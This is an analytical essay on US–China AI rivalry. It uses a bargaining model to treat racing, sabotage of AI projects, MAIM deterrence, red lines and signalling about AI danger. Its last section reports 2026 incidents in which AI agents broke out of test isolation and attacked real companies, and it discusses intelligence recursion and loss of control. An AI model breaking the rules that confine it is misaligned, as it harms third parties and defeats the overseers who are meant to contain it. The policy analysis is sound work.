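A thinks the race has a 90 percent chance of ending safely, in which case A would win 60 percent of the time. Racing is therefore worth (0.9 × 0.6 × 100) − (0.1 × 100) − 5 = 39 to A. For B the same calculation gives (0.2 × 0.4 × 100) − (0.8 × 100) − 5 = −77.

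B would dread this race even if it were sure to win, because it thinks a disaster would follow most victories. Certain victory would raise its expected result only to −65. B therefore worries mainly about how far the race goes, which A can decide without B's consent. *We're all going to die?* describes the work of the late political scientist Nathan Sears, who called this kind of situation "survival interdependence", meaning that whether one state survives depends on what others do, even if they do not recognize it.

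Suppose first that the two states must divide the benefits of any halt equally. Stopping at 40 is then worth 20 to A, stopping at 60 is worth 27.4 after allowing for its 2 percent chance of disaster, and stopping at 80 is worth 33. All three are less than the 39 A expects from racing, so it refuses every stop. B would accept any of them. Even the stop at 80, where B thinks disaster is as likely as not, is worth −30 to B, much better than the −77 it expects from racing.

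If the states can divide the benefits unequally, all three stops become acceptable. A would need at least 97.5 percent of the benefits at 40, about 70 percent at 60 or about 58 percent at 80. B would accept any of the three with no benefits at all, because its fear leaves it with such a poor alternative that almost any halt is an improvement.

That fear may also leave B with bad terms. If A insists on getting as much as it expects from racing, B does best by stopping at 40 and handing over 39 of the 40 units. B's expected result is then about −1, compared with about −5 for the equivalent deal at 60 and −33 at 80. A real government seems unlikely to give up nearly all the benefits of AI for a halt that its rival considers needless. The split required at 80 looks more like an ordinary diplomatic bargain, but B thinks stopping there carries a 50 percent chance of disaster.

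### When the cautious state can attack

So far B has had no alternative to the race. Suppose now that it can try to sabotage A's AI project, and that trying lowers B's payoff by 5. If the sabotage works, the race ends early and each state is left with 20. If it fails, the race goes on as before. B thinks the sabotage has a 90 percent chance of working, while A thinks the chance is 20 percent.

B now expects (0.9 × 20) + (0.1 × −77) − 5 = 5.3 if the talks fail, so it would attack rather than race. A, which expects the attack but doubts that it will succeed, expects (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 39) = 35.2. With these reservation values, the smallest shares are:

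| Stop | A's smallest share | B's smallest share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 88% | 19% | 107% |
| 60 | 63% | 53% | 116% |
| 80 | 53% | 138% | 191% |

Every stop fails. At 80, B would refuse even if it received all the benefits.

A thinks the attack has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, while B thinks it has a 90 percent chance. B's reservation value has risen by 82.3 because B believes it has found a way out of a race that terrifies it. A's has fallen by only 3.8 because A thinks the attack will probably fail. The sum of the two values has therefore risen from −38 to 40.5, which is more than the 40 that a stop at 40 would give them to divide. This is mutual optimism of the kind Blainey described, except that the two sides disagree about an act of sabotage instead of a war.

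The disagreement about danger still matters through the sabotage option, which B considers only because it thinks the race is so dangerous. The more a government fears its rival's project, the more it gains from believing it could stop that project by itself.

Governments could easily arrive at such different estimates. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its computer systems, so that both sides expected to win. If B has hidden access to A's data centers, its 90 percent estimate may be well founded, but it cannot show A the evidence without losing the access. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, Fearon describes an opposite effect, in which a military that knows it may have been penetrated loses confidence in its ability to carry out any complex operation. This could discourage both sides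 from starting one. Both effects are plausible, but Fearon's requires leaders on each side to take the possibility of undetected intrusions seriously, and to about the same degree.

### Copying the race

Without sabotage, the bargaining range in this example would not have been empty. More generally, disagreement about the threshold cannot empty the range when the states can divide the benefits as they like, they agree on each side's odds of winning, and neither can use force.

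Suppose that the race would run to level R, that state i would win it with probability pi, and that racing costs that state ci. The race is then worth

(1 − Fi(R))piR − Fi(R)L − ci.

Now suppose that the states agree to develop AI together up to the same level R, and that state i receives a share pi of the benefits. This agreement is worth

(1 − Fi(R))piR − Fi(R)L.

If the two states move together, each faces the same risk of disaster it expected from the race and receives with certainty the average of what it would have won. Each is therefore better off by ci, the cost of racing, whatever it believes about the danger. In the example, the two states could go to 100 together and divide the benefits 60 to 40. A would then expect 44 instead of 39, and B would expect −72 instead of −77.

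B would hardly call this a success, because it thinks the agreed level brings an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and it gains only the 5 units it saves by not racing. The argument shows that both states prefer some agreement to the race, but not that the agreement is safe, or that the more cautious government would consider it even moderately safe. If A were also willing to give up capability for a larger share, B could do much better, as the deals at 40, 60 and 80 showed, but how much better depends on the particular estimates.

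The 60–40 deal depends on all three conditions. It is impossible if the benefits cannot be transferred, as with a permanent military lead. If the states disagree about the odds of winning, the shares they require may add up to more than the whole. Suppose both adopt A's relaxed view of the danger, but each expects to win with probability 0.7. Each then demands about 64 percent of the benefits for stopping at 100, and more at any lower stopping point, so no deal is possible even though they agree about the danger. Force creates a similar problem, because an agreement must then match what each side expects from an attack, and those expectations may differ.

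### Risk aversion and a short list of stops

The argument assumed that governments care only about average results. Governments that dislike gambling would find the joint deal more attractive. If disaster is avoided, A gets either 100 or nothing from the race, but a certain 60 from the joint deal. The deal carries the same chance of disaster as before.

For example, suppose each government values a prize at the square root of its size, so that 100 is worth 10 to it and 36 is worth 6. A's 60 percent chance of 100 is then worth 6, so A would accept a certain 36 instead. B would accept a certain 16 instead of its 40 percent chance. Together they need only 52 of the 100 units, even before counting what they save by not racing. Leaders who enjoy risk would be harder to satisfy, but Fearon's original model excludes them too.

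Risk aversion also makes the sabotage example less discouraging. The stop at 40 comes closest of the three to working, with the two states together demanding about 42.6 units when only 40 are available. A's alternative is a gamble with results ranging from a large prize to a disaster, and even a mild dislike of such gambles would lower its demand by the required 2.6 units. The example proves that sabotage can remove every acceptable stopping point, but very cautious governments would have to disagree more widely for that to happen.

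A shortage of verifiable stops is a more serious problem for the general argument. The guaranteed deal is at or near the level the race would reach, and the states may be unable to verify that both have stopped there. Suppose they can verify only the stop at 40, and that A's chance of winning is 0.7 instead of 0.6. Racing is then worth 48 to A, so A would refuse to stop at 40 even if it received everything. If A shared B's view of the danger, it would readily accept the same stop. In this case, disagreement about the threshold prevents a deal even without sabotage.

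That case may be close to the real one. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI assessed catastrophic AI risk for the US government, told Shapira that the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped does not exist today. If it arrives piecemeal, inspectors will probably be able to check some kinds of halt long before others. The two governments would then have to choose among the halts they could check, which might not include a level that suits both.

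### Deterrence by sabotage

In the example, the option to sabotage made an agreement impossible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect it to have nearly the opposite effect. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under it, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, and a state that expected this would see no point in making the bid.

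*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, breaks the reasoning into steps, using China as the state that is behind. A country that reached superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. China would therefore rather risk war than let the United States get there alone, and would threaten to sabotage American projects. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China. Both countries would then hold back without either having to attack.

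B's motive in the example, fear that an AI system will escape control, could also motivate a racing state's allies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defense of the proposal, that even allies would have cause for alarm because such a system would threaten them too.

MAIM also differs from its nuclear model, which relies on retaliation after an attack, in that a state strikes while its rival's project is still under way. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They argue that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it, because the prospect of losing the project is enough to make it less attractive.

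Whether this deters A depends on how likely A thinks sabotage is to work. If A agreed with B that it had a 90 percent chance of working, A's reservation value would fall to 21.9. A would then accept about 55 percent of the benefits at 40, which B would willingly grant. But A puts the chance at only 20 percent, so the threat barely changes its demands. The sabotage option therefore makes agreement easier when both sides think it would work, and harder when only the side holding it does.

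Analysts disagree about how well sabotage would work. One skeptical account is *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of superintelligence. It points out that a developer can recover from a corrupted training run by going back to an earlier saved copy, and that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild a ruined data center or move its work elsewhere.

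Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They argue that the most advanced AI development needs data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and that security at most AI companies is lax. Protecting all of this in the near term would take significant time and effort and slow a company relative to its competitors. They also think MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend heavily on defenses and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

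These are public disagreements between people who have studied the same question and largely the same examples. Two governments, each with secret knowledge of its own defenses and its rival's weaknesses, could easily be further apart, so the gap between A's 20 percent and B's 90 percent is less artificial than it may look.

Sabotage may also become harder over time. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favor deterrence over racing, partly because it would slow both sides down. But they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert tampering, only missile strikes would be left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MAIM requires narrow conditions in which security is good enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing AI systems, but poor enough for a rival state to see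 what is happening and interfere.

### Where to draw the red line

A threat deters only if its target has some idea of what would trigger it. Deterrence theorists call the triggering act a red line. Hendrycks and colleagues aim their threat at "destabilizing" AI projects, but they define the term loosely. In the bargaining model, setting a red line is much like choosing a stopping point, except that one state announces the level and backs it with force. A government that thinks danger begins at 60 will want the line below 60. Its rival may see that line as an unjustified attempt to hold it back.

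MIRI sets three requirements for a red line: no state can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, rivals can monitor it, and the threatening state can communicate it clearly. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line where thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, each generation designing the next. He and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion", and he expects it to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

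MIRI objects that this line comes too late. A recursion might move faster than a foreign government could respond, and by then there would be very little room for error. It might also have no clear beginning. AI systems speed up AI research a little more with each generation, so a state could approach full automation through many small advances, none of which would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney raise the same difficulty, which strategists call salami slicing. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in building AI is arguably already an early stage of the recursion.

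Moving the line earlier creates other problems. A system trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if no one intended it, so a line drawn around dangerous research would also cover much ordinary development. Developers often cannot predict how capable their next system will be. They can also make a finished system more capable by training it further or giving it better tools, so a project that was below the line when an inspector tested it might later cross it.

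AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines for automated research would work. One thought making a line more concrete would leave it "more decoupled" from the danger it was supposed to prevent. For example, a government can count the chips in a data center, but the count is a poor guide to whether people could still control the AI running on them. Another participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

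Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would be too vague. But they expect governments to clarify their threats through continuing talks, and if talks fail, a government can use early, limited sabotage to show the rival that it has gone too far. They answer the objection about speed by noting that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence. If it proved faster, they add, governments that had built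 up inspection could enforce an earlier line.

Mueller writes in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that an explicit line makes a threat more believable, but it also lets the rival know how close it can safely go, and leaders dislike promises that reduce their freedom of action. He notes that both American and Russian leaders have declined in the past decade to carry out such threats after a rival ignored them.

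Hendrycks and Khoja's examples seem less reassuring when the two states disagree about the danger. American and Russian officials may be unsure how much damage to a power grid would bring retaliation, but they agree that a ruined grid is a serious harm, whereas A and B disagree about whether a system at level 60 is dangerous. If B warns vaguely against "reckless" development, A can sincerely believe it is complying while B prepares to attack. B's early sabotage would then look to A like an unprovoked attack on a safe project, and A might respond by hardening its defenses or speeding up. Talks could reveal the misunderstanding beforehand, but they would not resolve the underlying disagreement.

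MIRI suggests placing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Rivals could monitor these more easily, though MIRI concedes that stopping there would delay other benefits of AI. In the example, this resembles the stop at 40, which is the easiest to accept for a state that fears the danger and requires the greatest sacrifice from one that does not. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) identifies monitoring as the main problem for the whole scheme, because a state cannot respond to progress it does not see.

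### Preventive attack and what leaders believe

An attack on a rival's AI project would be preventive, meaning that a state launches it to weaken the rival before an expected threat has fully developed. Mueller argues that the risk of such attacks depends less on the actual pace of AI progress than on what leaders believe about it. A state might attack over progress that its rival has only appeared to make, or do nothing about a real advance because it did not understand the advance's importance.

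This applies to both of the beliefs that ruined the bargain between A and B. B attacks because of what it believes about the danger and about sabotage. Even if the threshold lay above 100 and A's defenses were excellent, neither fact would prevent the attack unless B learned of it beforehand.

Mueller describes three broad ways to prevent such an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and making peace more attractive. The first would have to be extraordinarily effective against B. Mueller notes that an attacker who loses little by trying has little reason not to, even if the attack will probably fail. Sabotage lowers B's payoff by only 5 and could spare it a race worth −77, so by B's own estimates it is worth trying whenever the chance of success exceeds about 5 percent.

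Punishment would have to be severe to deter B. If B is 90 percent confident of success, it will attack unless the total cost, including any retaliation it expects, exceeds about 87 units. The cost of nuclear retaliation could exceed that, and Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. But as Mueller points out, a state cannot easily deter an attack that the attacker expects to keep secret, and few would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a small act of sabotage.

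Making peace more attractive brings the states back to bargaining. Mueller suggests, among other things, sharing technology, being more open about research and reassuring the rival that one has no imperial ambitions. Assurances of good intentions might calm a government that feared domination, but they would do less for B, which would fear A's AI even if A were friendly. B would need evidence about the AI itself, or a real slowdown.

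Mueller is fairly optimistic. He thinks that leaders tend to avoid large risks they recognize and that successful deterrence is common, and he sees no clear reason why it should work less well for AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He also thinks China might not want to attack if it fell behind, since its leaders might let American companies do the expensive early work and then copy or steal the results. That strategy makes sense for a government worried about losing the race, but it would not help one that expected the winner's AI to escape control. Such a government would already believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous, so Mueller's exception would apply.

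### One willing actor is enough

Either state can prevent a joint halt by carrying on alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing research that could be dangerous. Each makes a fallible estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic member favors it, so the group will act too often, even if its members are right on average and none of them is reckless.

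The problem grows with the number of actors. Suppose that going ahead would be a mistake, and that each actor has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be safe. With two independent actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 19 percent. With five it is 41 percent. A rivalry between two states can involve more than two actors, because several companies in each state may be able to continue on their own unless their governments restrain them. But the actors' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because AI researchers in different countries read much of the same work. This overlap makes it less likely that one actor is wrong when the others are right, but more likely that all of them are wrong together.

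In the example, A's estimate of the danger decides what happens to both states. If the true chance of disaster at 100 were 45 percent, halfway between the two estimates, racing would be worth −17 to A by its own values, and A would have harmed itself by trusting its own lower estimate. A's willingness to go on when B would not is some evidence that A's estimate is too low, just as making the highest bid in an auction is some evidence that the bidder has overvalued the item.

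Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their reasons and give weight to each other's judgment, sometimes to the point of deferring to it. This is easier for colleagues with the same goals than for rival states. To give weight to B's estimate, A would have to believe that B had stated it honestly, even though B gains from a halt that makes A lose its lead.

The curse also applies to sabotage, but in the opposite direction. A single state can attack a project, just as a single state can continue one, so the decision to attack falls to whichever government is most afraid of the danger and most confident in its saboteurs. An overconfident A may still cross the threshold, but now an overly frightened B may also start a conflict over a system that was never dangerous.

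## What the rivals say about AI danger and why it is discounted

In the worked example, A put the chance of disaster at the end of the race at 10 percent and B put it at 80 percent. Neither the United States nor China appears to have published such an estimate, or to have said at what level of capability it expects people to lose control of AI. Officials in both countries speak in general terms about leadership, safeguards and risk, so outsiders have to guess how far apart the two governments' views are. Each government also has to guess how sincere the other's statements are, because both can gain by exaggerating the danger or playing it down.

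### The American government

The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, says the US government consciously decided not to regulate AI. His main evidence is the legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026. In it, the administration asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to stop states from passing laws that conflict with a national strategy of "global AI dominance". In May, President Trump put off signing an order on voluntary safety reviews, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. In June he signed a weaker version, asking some companies to submit powerful new models to the government 30 days before releasing them.

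Trump took the same position in September, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report of his view that a smart president is enough to control AI. CBS News and the Associated Press reported that later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. He signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

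None of these statements rules out a loss of control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named uncontrollable autonomous AI agents as a possible subject for the talks that the two countries plan to begin in November. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would do what its makers intended. An official could have made all of Trump's statements either after studying the question and deciding that the danger threshold was far off, or without ever having thought about it.

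The administration also acts less single-mindedly than it talks. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government wholly committed to winning a race would be unlikely to do that.

### The Chinese government

Chinese officials have written about loss of control in more detail. The main texts come from TC260, a committee under China's internet regulator that drafts many of the country's technical standards for AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the second version of the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025. In the framework, an appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. The suggested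 safeguards include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer think it reflects real concern because its main audience seems to be Chinese. A government has less reason to mislead its own standards bodies than to mislead a rival. The first version led to domestic technical standards within months, and TC260 released the second at a national cybersecurity event instead of taking it to the United Nations General Assembly a week later.

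A third version followed on September 14, 2026, ten days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet. The timing was probably routine rather than diplomatic, since Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) places the release at the opening of the same annual cybersecurity event. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. It calls for vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. A page later, the framework makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

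In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, the policy lists "operational loss of control" among the risks and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behavior. This is milder than full loss of control, because the developer can still recover. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

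Chinese officials count more things as AI safety risks than American ones do. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, contrasts American proposals, which focus on how powerful a model is, with a Chinese list that also covers ideological security, cultural diversity and the gap between those with advanced AI and those without it. According to the commentary, the new Chinese framework even lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk inherent in AI. If so, Americans who propose chip controls in the name of safety are proposing something the framework treats as a danger.

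TC260's second framework also grades risks, but its grades combine an AI system's level of intelligence with the nature and scale of its use. The same model could therefore receive different grades in a hospital and in a toy shop. This may help a regulator, but it does not indicate the capability at which people would lose control of AI.

The United States fits the relaxed A of the example fairly well, but China, usually described as the country behind, does not fit the frightened B. China makes innovation its first priority, which no government that saw an 80 percent chance of catastrophe would do. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to the opportunities of AI than to its risks, in both words and practice. The two countries' visible disagreement is mostly about how much to regulate and which risks matter, and it might hide either a wide gap over the threshold or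 almost none.

### Scientists and companies

Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree" on the risks and differ in how they frame and rank them. He knows both communities, but this is one person's impression. A survey asking researchers in both countries the same questions about loss of control would be a better test.

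Within each country, experts disagree sharply. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance of an AI takeover if nothing slowed development. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Fearon gives no estimate and doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence.

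These people are estimating different things. A system can seek power and fail to get it, and humanity could lose control of AI without dying out. The dates differ as well, and the 2023 survey is older than the systems that prompted this year's warnings. Even allowing for these differences, either government can find a respected expert to support almost any position.

The closest thing to a public estimate of the threshold comes from a company executive, Amodei, who predicted in his essay that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. Anyone who knows how fast AI is improving can translate that timeframe roughly into a level of capability. But it is one person's forecast, and the US government has not adopted it.

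Chinese scientists have also issued warnings. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Concordia AI presented a report on 47 leading models. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) lists the report's main concerns, including models that can find software flaws by themselves, early signs of AI systems improving themselves, and research cycles that have shrunk from years to days, leaving people little time to review the results. Jin Yaochu of Westlake University told the conference that people trust AI too much, and that systems of many agents working together may behave in dangerous and unpredictable ways. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted by China Daily (2025), called the growing official emphasis on human control a "major leap".

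Companies often seem to support both caution and rapid AI development. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in September that progress "should be slower", while his co-founder Greg Brockman supports a political fund that opposes AI rules on the grounds that they would help China overtake the United States. Alibaba helped to write TC260's second framework, and one of its safety specialists, speaking in Shanghai, called for closer monitoring of AI agents. But its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A foreign intelligence analyst could quote either company to support opposite conclusions.

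### What each side gains by misstating the danger

A trailing state benefits if the leader slows down. If it persuades the leader to pause for six months while it quietly keeps working, it gains six months on the leader. It therefore has a reason to describe the danger as nearer than it believes it is.

The leader usually has the opposite interest, because admitting to danger would strengthen demands for a halt. But it can gain by exaggerating the danger if it proposes keeping the technology from others as the remedy. Its companies may have their own motives. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the American lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story that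 China is racing toward superintelligence almost entirely to people associated with the United States.

Both states have reasons to hide incidents. A government that admits its systems have escaped supervision invites demands that it stop, and may also show saboteurs where its defenses are weak. Both also have reasons to hide how advanced their AI is. The leading state might provoke an attack by showing how far ahead it is, and the trailing state can expect worse terms in negotiations if it reveals how far behind it is. Hiding this is not very hard because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise.

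Secrecy about how capable each state's AI is may not always be harmful. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states that know exactly what it would take to build superintelligence are more inclined to race, because the leader becomes confident and the laggard desperate. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause attractive under more conditions. Hiding evidence of danger, however, seems to benefit only the government that the evidence would embarrass.

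### How much a warning should count

Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger threshold is near. B then announces that its researchers have found alarming signs and urges both countries to stop.

If B always reported its findings honestly, it would issue such a warning 90 percent of the time when the threshold was near and, because tests are imperfect, 10 percent of the time when it was far off. A would then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and multiply its odds that the threshold is near by the ratio of these two figures, which is 9. The odds would rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69 percent, so A should take the warning very seriously.

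If B is a laggard that would issue the same warning whatever it had found, the chance of a warning is 100 percent whether or not the danger is real. The ratio of the two chances is 1, so A's estimate stays at 20 percent, even though the warning may be true.

A real government would be unsure which kind of rival it faced. If A thinks B is equally likely to be honest or manipulative, the chance of a warning is 95 percent when the threshold is near (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) and 55 percent when it is far off (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1). A warning is therefore about 1.7 times as likely when the threshold is near, which raises A's estimate of the chance that it is near to only 30 percent.

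| A's prior belief that B is honest | A's estimate that the threshold is near, after the warning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 0% | 20% |

If A thinks there is even a 10 percent chance that B is manipulative, B's warning loses almost a third of its effect.

The warning also makes A trust B less. Before hearing it, A thought there was an even chance that B was honest. But A expected an honest B to warn only 26 percent of the time, while a manipulative B would always do so. After the warning, A should put the chance that B is honest at about 21 percent. A sincere warning can therefore leave a sceptical leader only slightly more worried about AI but much more suspicious of the rival.

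B's silence, by contrast, would have lowered A's estimate to about 3 percent, because only an honest B ever stays silent, and it does so mostly when the threshold is far off. In general, people learn most from statements that go against the speaker's interest, so a laggard learns almost nothing when a leader says AI is safe but should believe a leader that says its own AI is dangerous.

### Why Beijing dismissed a warning from the leader

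Amodei's essay looks like such a statement. His company is among the leaders and earns its money from the technology he wants to slow down. Yet Chinese officials and state media treated the essay as an attack.

One reason Amodei's warning is discounted is that he paired his call for a slowdown with a call for restrictions on China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington to sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. An editorial in *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

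A leader that wanted to protect its lead and did not believe in the danger at all would propose that package. Someone who sincerely feared both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead, as Amodei seems to, would propose it too, so the proposal does not help Beijing tell the two apart. Beijing would have found it more persuasive if the United States had been urged to slow down without any new restrictions on China, though it might have been impossible to get Washington to agree to that.

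The Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded on September 14 that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* translates the phrase for fearmongering as "spreading threat narratives". The next day, Guo himself gave much of the same warning, saying that the speed of AI development made it all the more important to strengthen safeguards against the technology "getting out of control".

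The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, drawing on the *Washington Post*, describes a similar reaction from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In an article published the same weekend as the essay, he complained that countries use national security as a cover for denying others advanced technology. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China to work with it on safety while restricting China's access to computing power.

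Under the simple account of incentives, a laggard should welcome any suggestion that the leader slow down and add warnings of its own, but in this episode Beijing denounced the suggestion. One explanation is that a joint slowdown, unlike a halt by the leader alone, would leave the laggard behind, perhaps permanently. Chinese officials may also have suspected that American companies would not slow down, whatever they said. Or they may have been more worried in private than in public, since open agreement with Amodei would have strengthened his case for chip controls. Their public dismissal is a poor guide to what they believe, for the same reasons they had for discounting his warning.

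### Acts that cost something

If words are cheap, a worried state or company can try a costly signal instead. This works only within a certain range of costs.

Suppose a leader gains 6 if it persuades a rival to slow down. A short pause in which the leader loses 1 is not evidence that it is worried, because an unworried leader would also give up 1 to gain 6. Now suppose the leader loses 8 from a long halt, but a leader that believes the threshold is near values the halt itself at 10 because it expects to avoid a disaster. The worried leader would halt even if the rival ignored it. An unworried leader would refuse, because it would lose 2 overall even if the halt completely convinced the rival. A rival that sees the long halt can therefore conclude that the leader is worried.

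If halting meant a loss of 20, even the worried leader would refuse, since it could gain at most 16. The absence of a dramatic gesture therefore doesn't prove that nobody is afraid.

Such a signal could be halting work, disclosing an incident that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to lawsuits, or withholding a finished model that could have earned money. In each case, a rival has to judge how much the act actually hurt the company, and whether an unworried company would have done the same for ordinary business reasons.

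### Disclosures and pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, joined the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them.

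OpenAI's admission was less of a sacrifice than it might seem, because the company could hardly have expected to keep quiet for long. Hugging Face had made the attack public on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI did publish a technical report, and METR and another outside group published theirs the same day. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anthropic's disclosure looks more voluntary, though it came two weeks after the Hugging Face attack became news.

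However, the value of these disclosures does not depend entirely on what OpenAI and Anthropic lost by making them. The victims are real companies that can confirm what happened, so a rival government need not take the two developers at their word. China's internet regulator seems to have been paying attention. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior official there, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems outside. The description closely fits the summer's incidents, though they may not have prompted it.

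An AI system's break-in at a well-defended company is evidence that the system is hard to control, but also that it is a good weapon. Chen wrote in his article that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. An official who sees the models that way may want China to catch up faster.

The pauses were more varied. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and a report by Axios describe a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares the company's latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 and began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier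 training for several weeks. These pauses required relatively little sacrifice, and any company whose agents had just broken into someone else's computers would probably have done something similar while it repaired its defenses, even if it thought loss of control was decades away.

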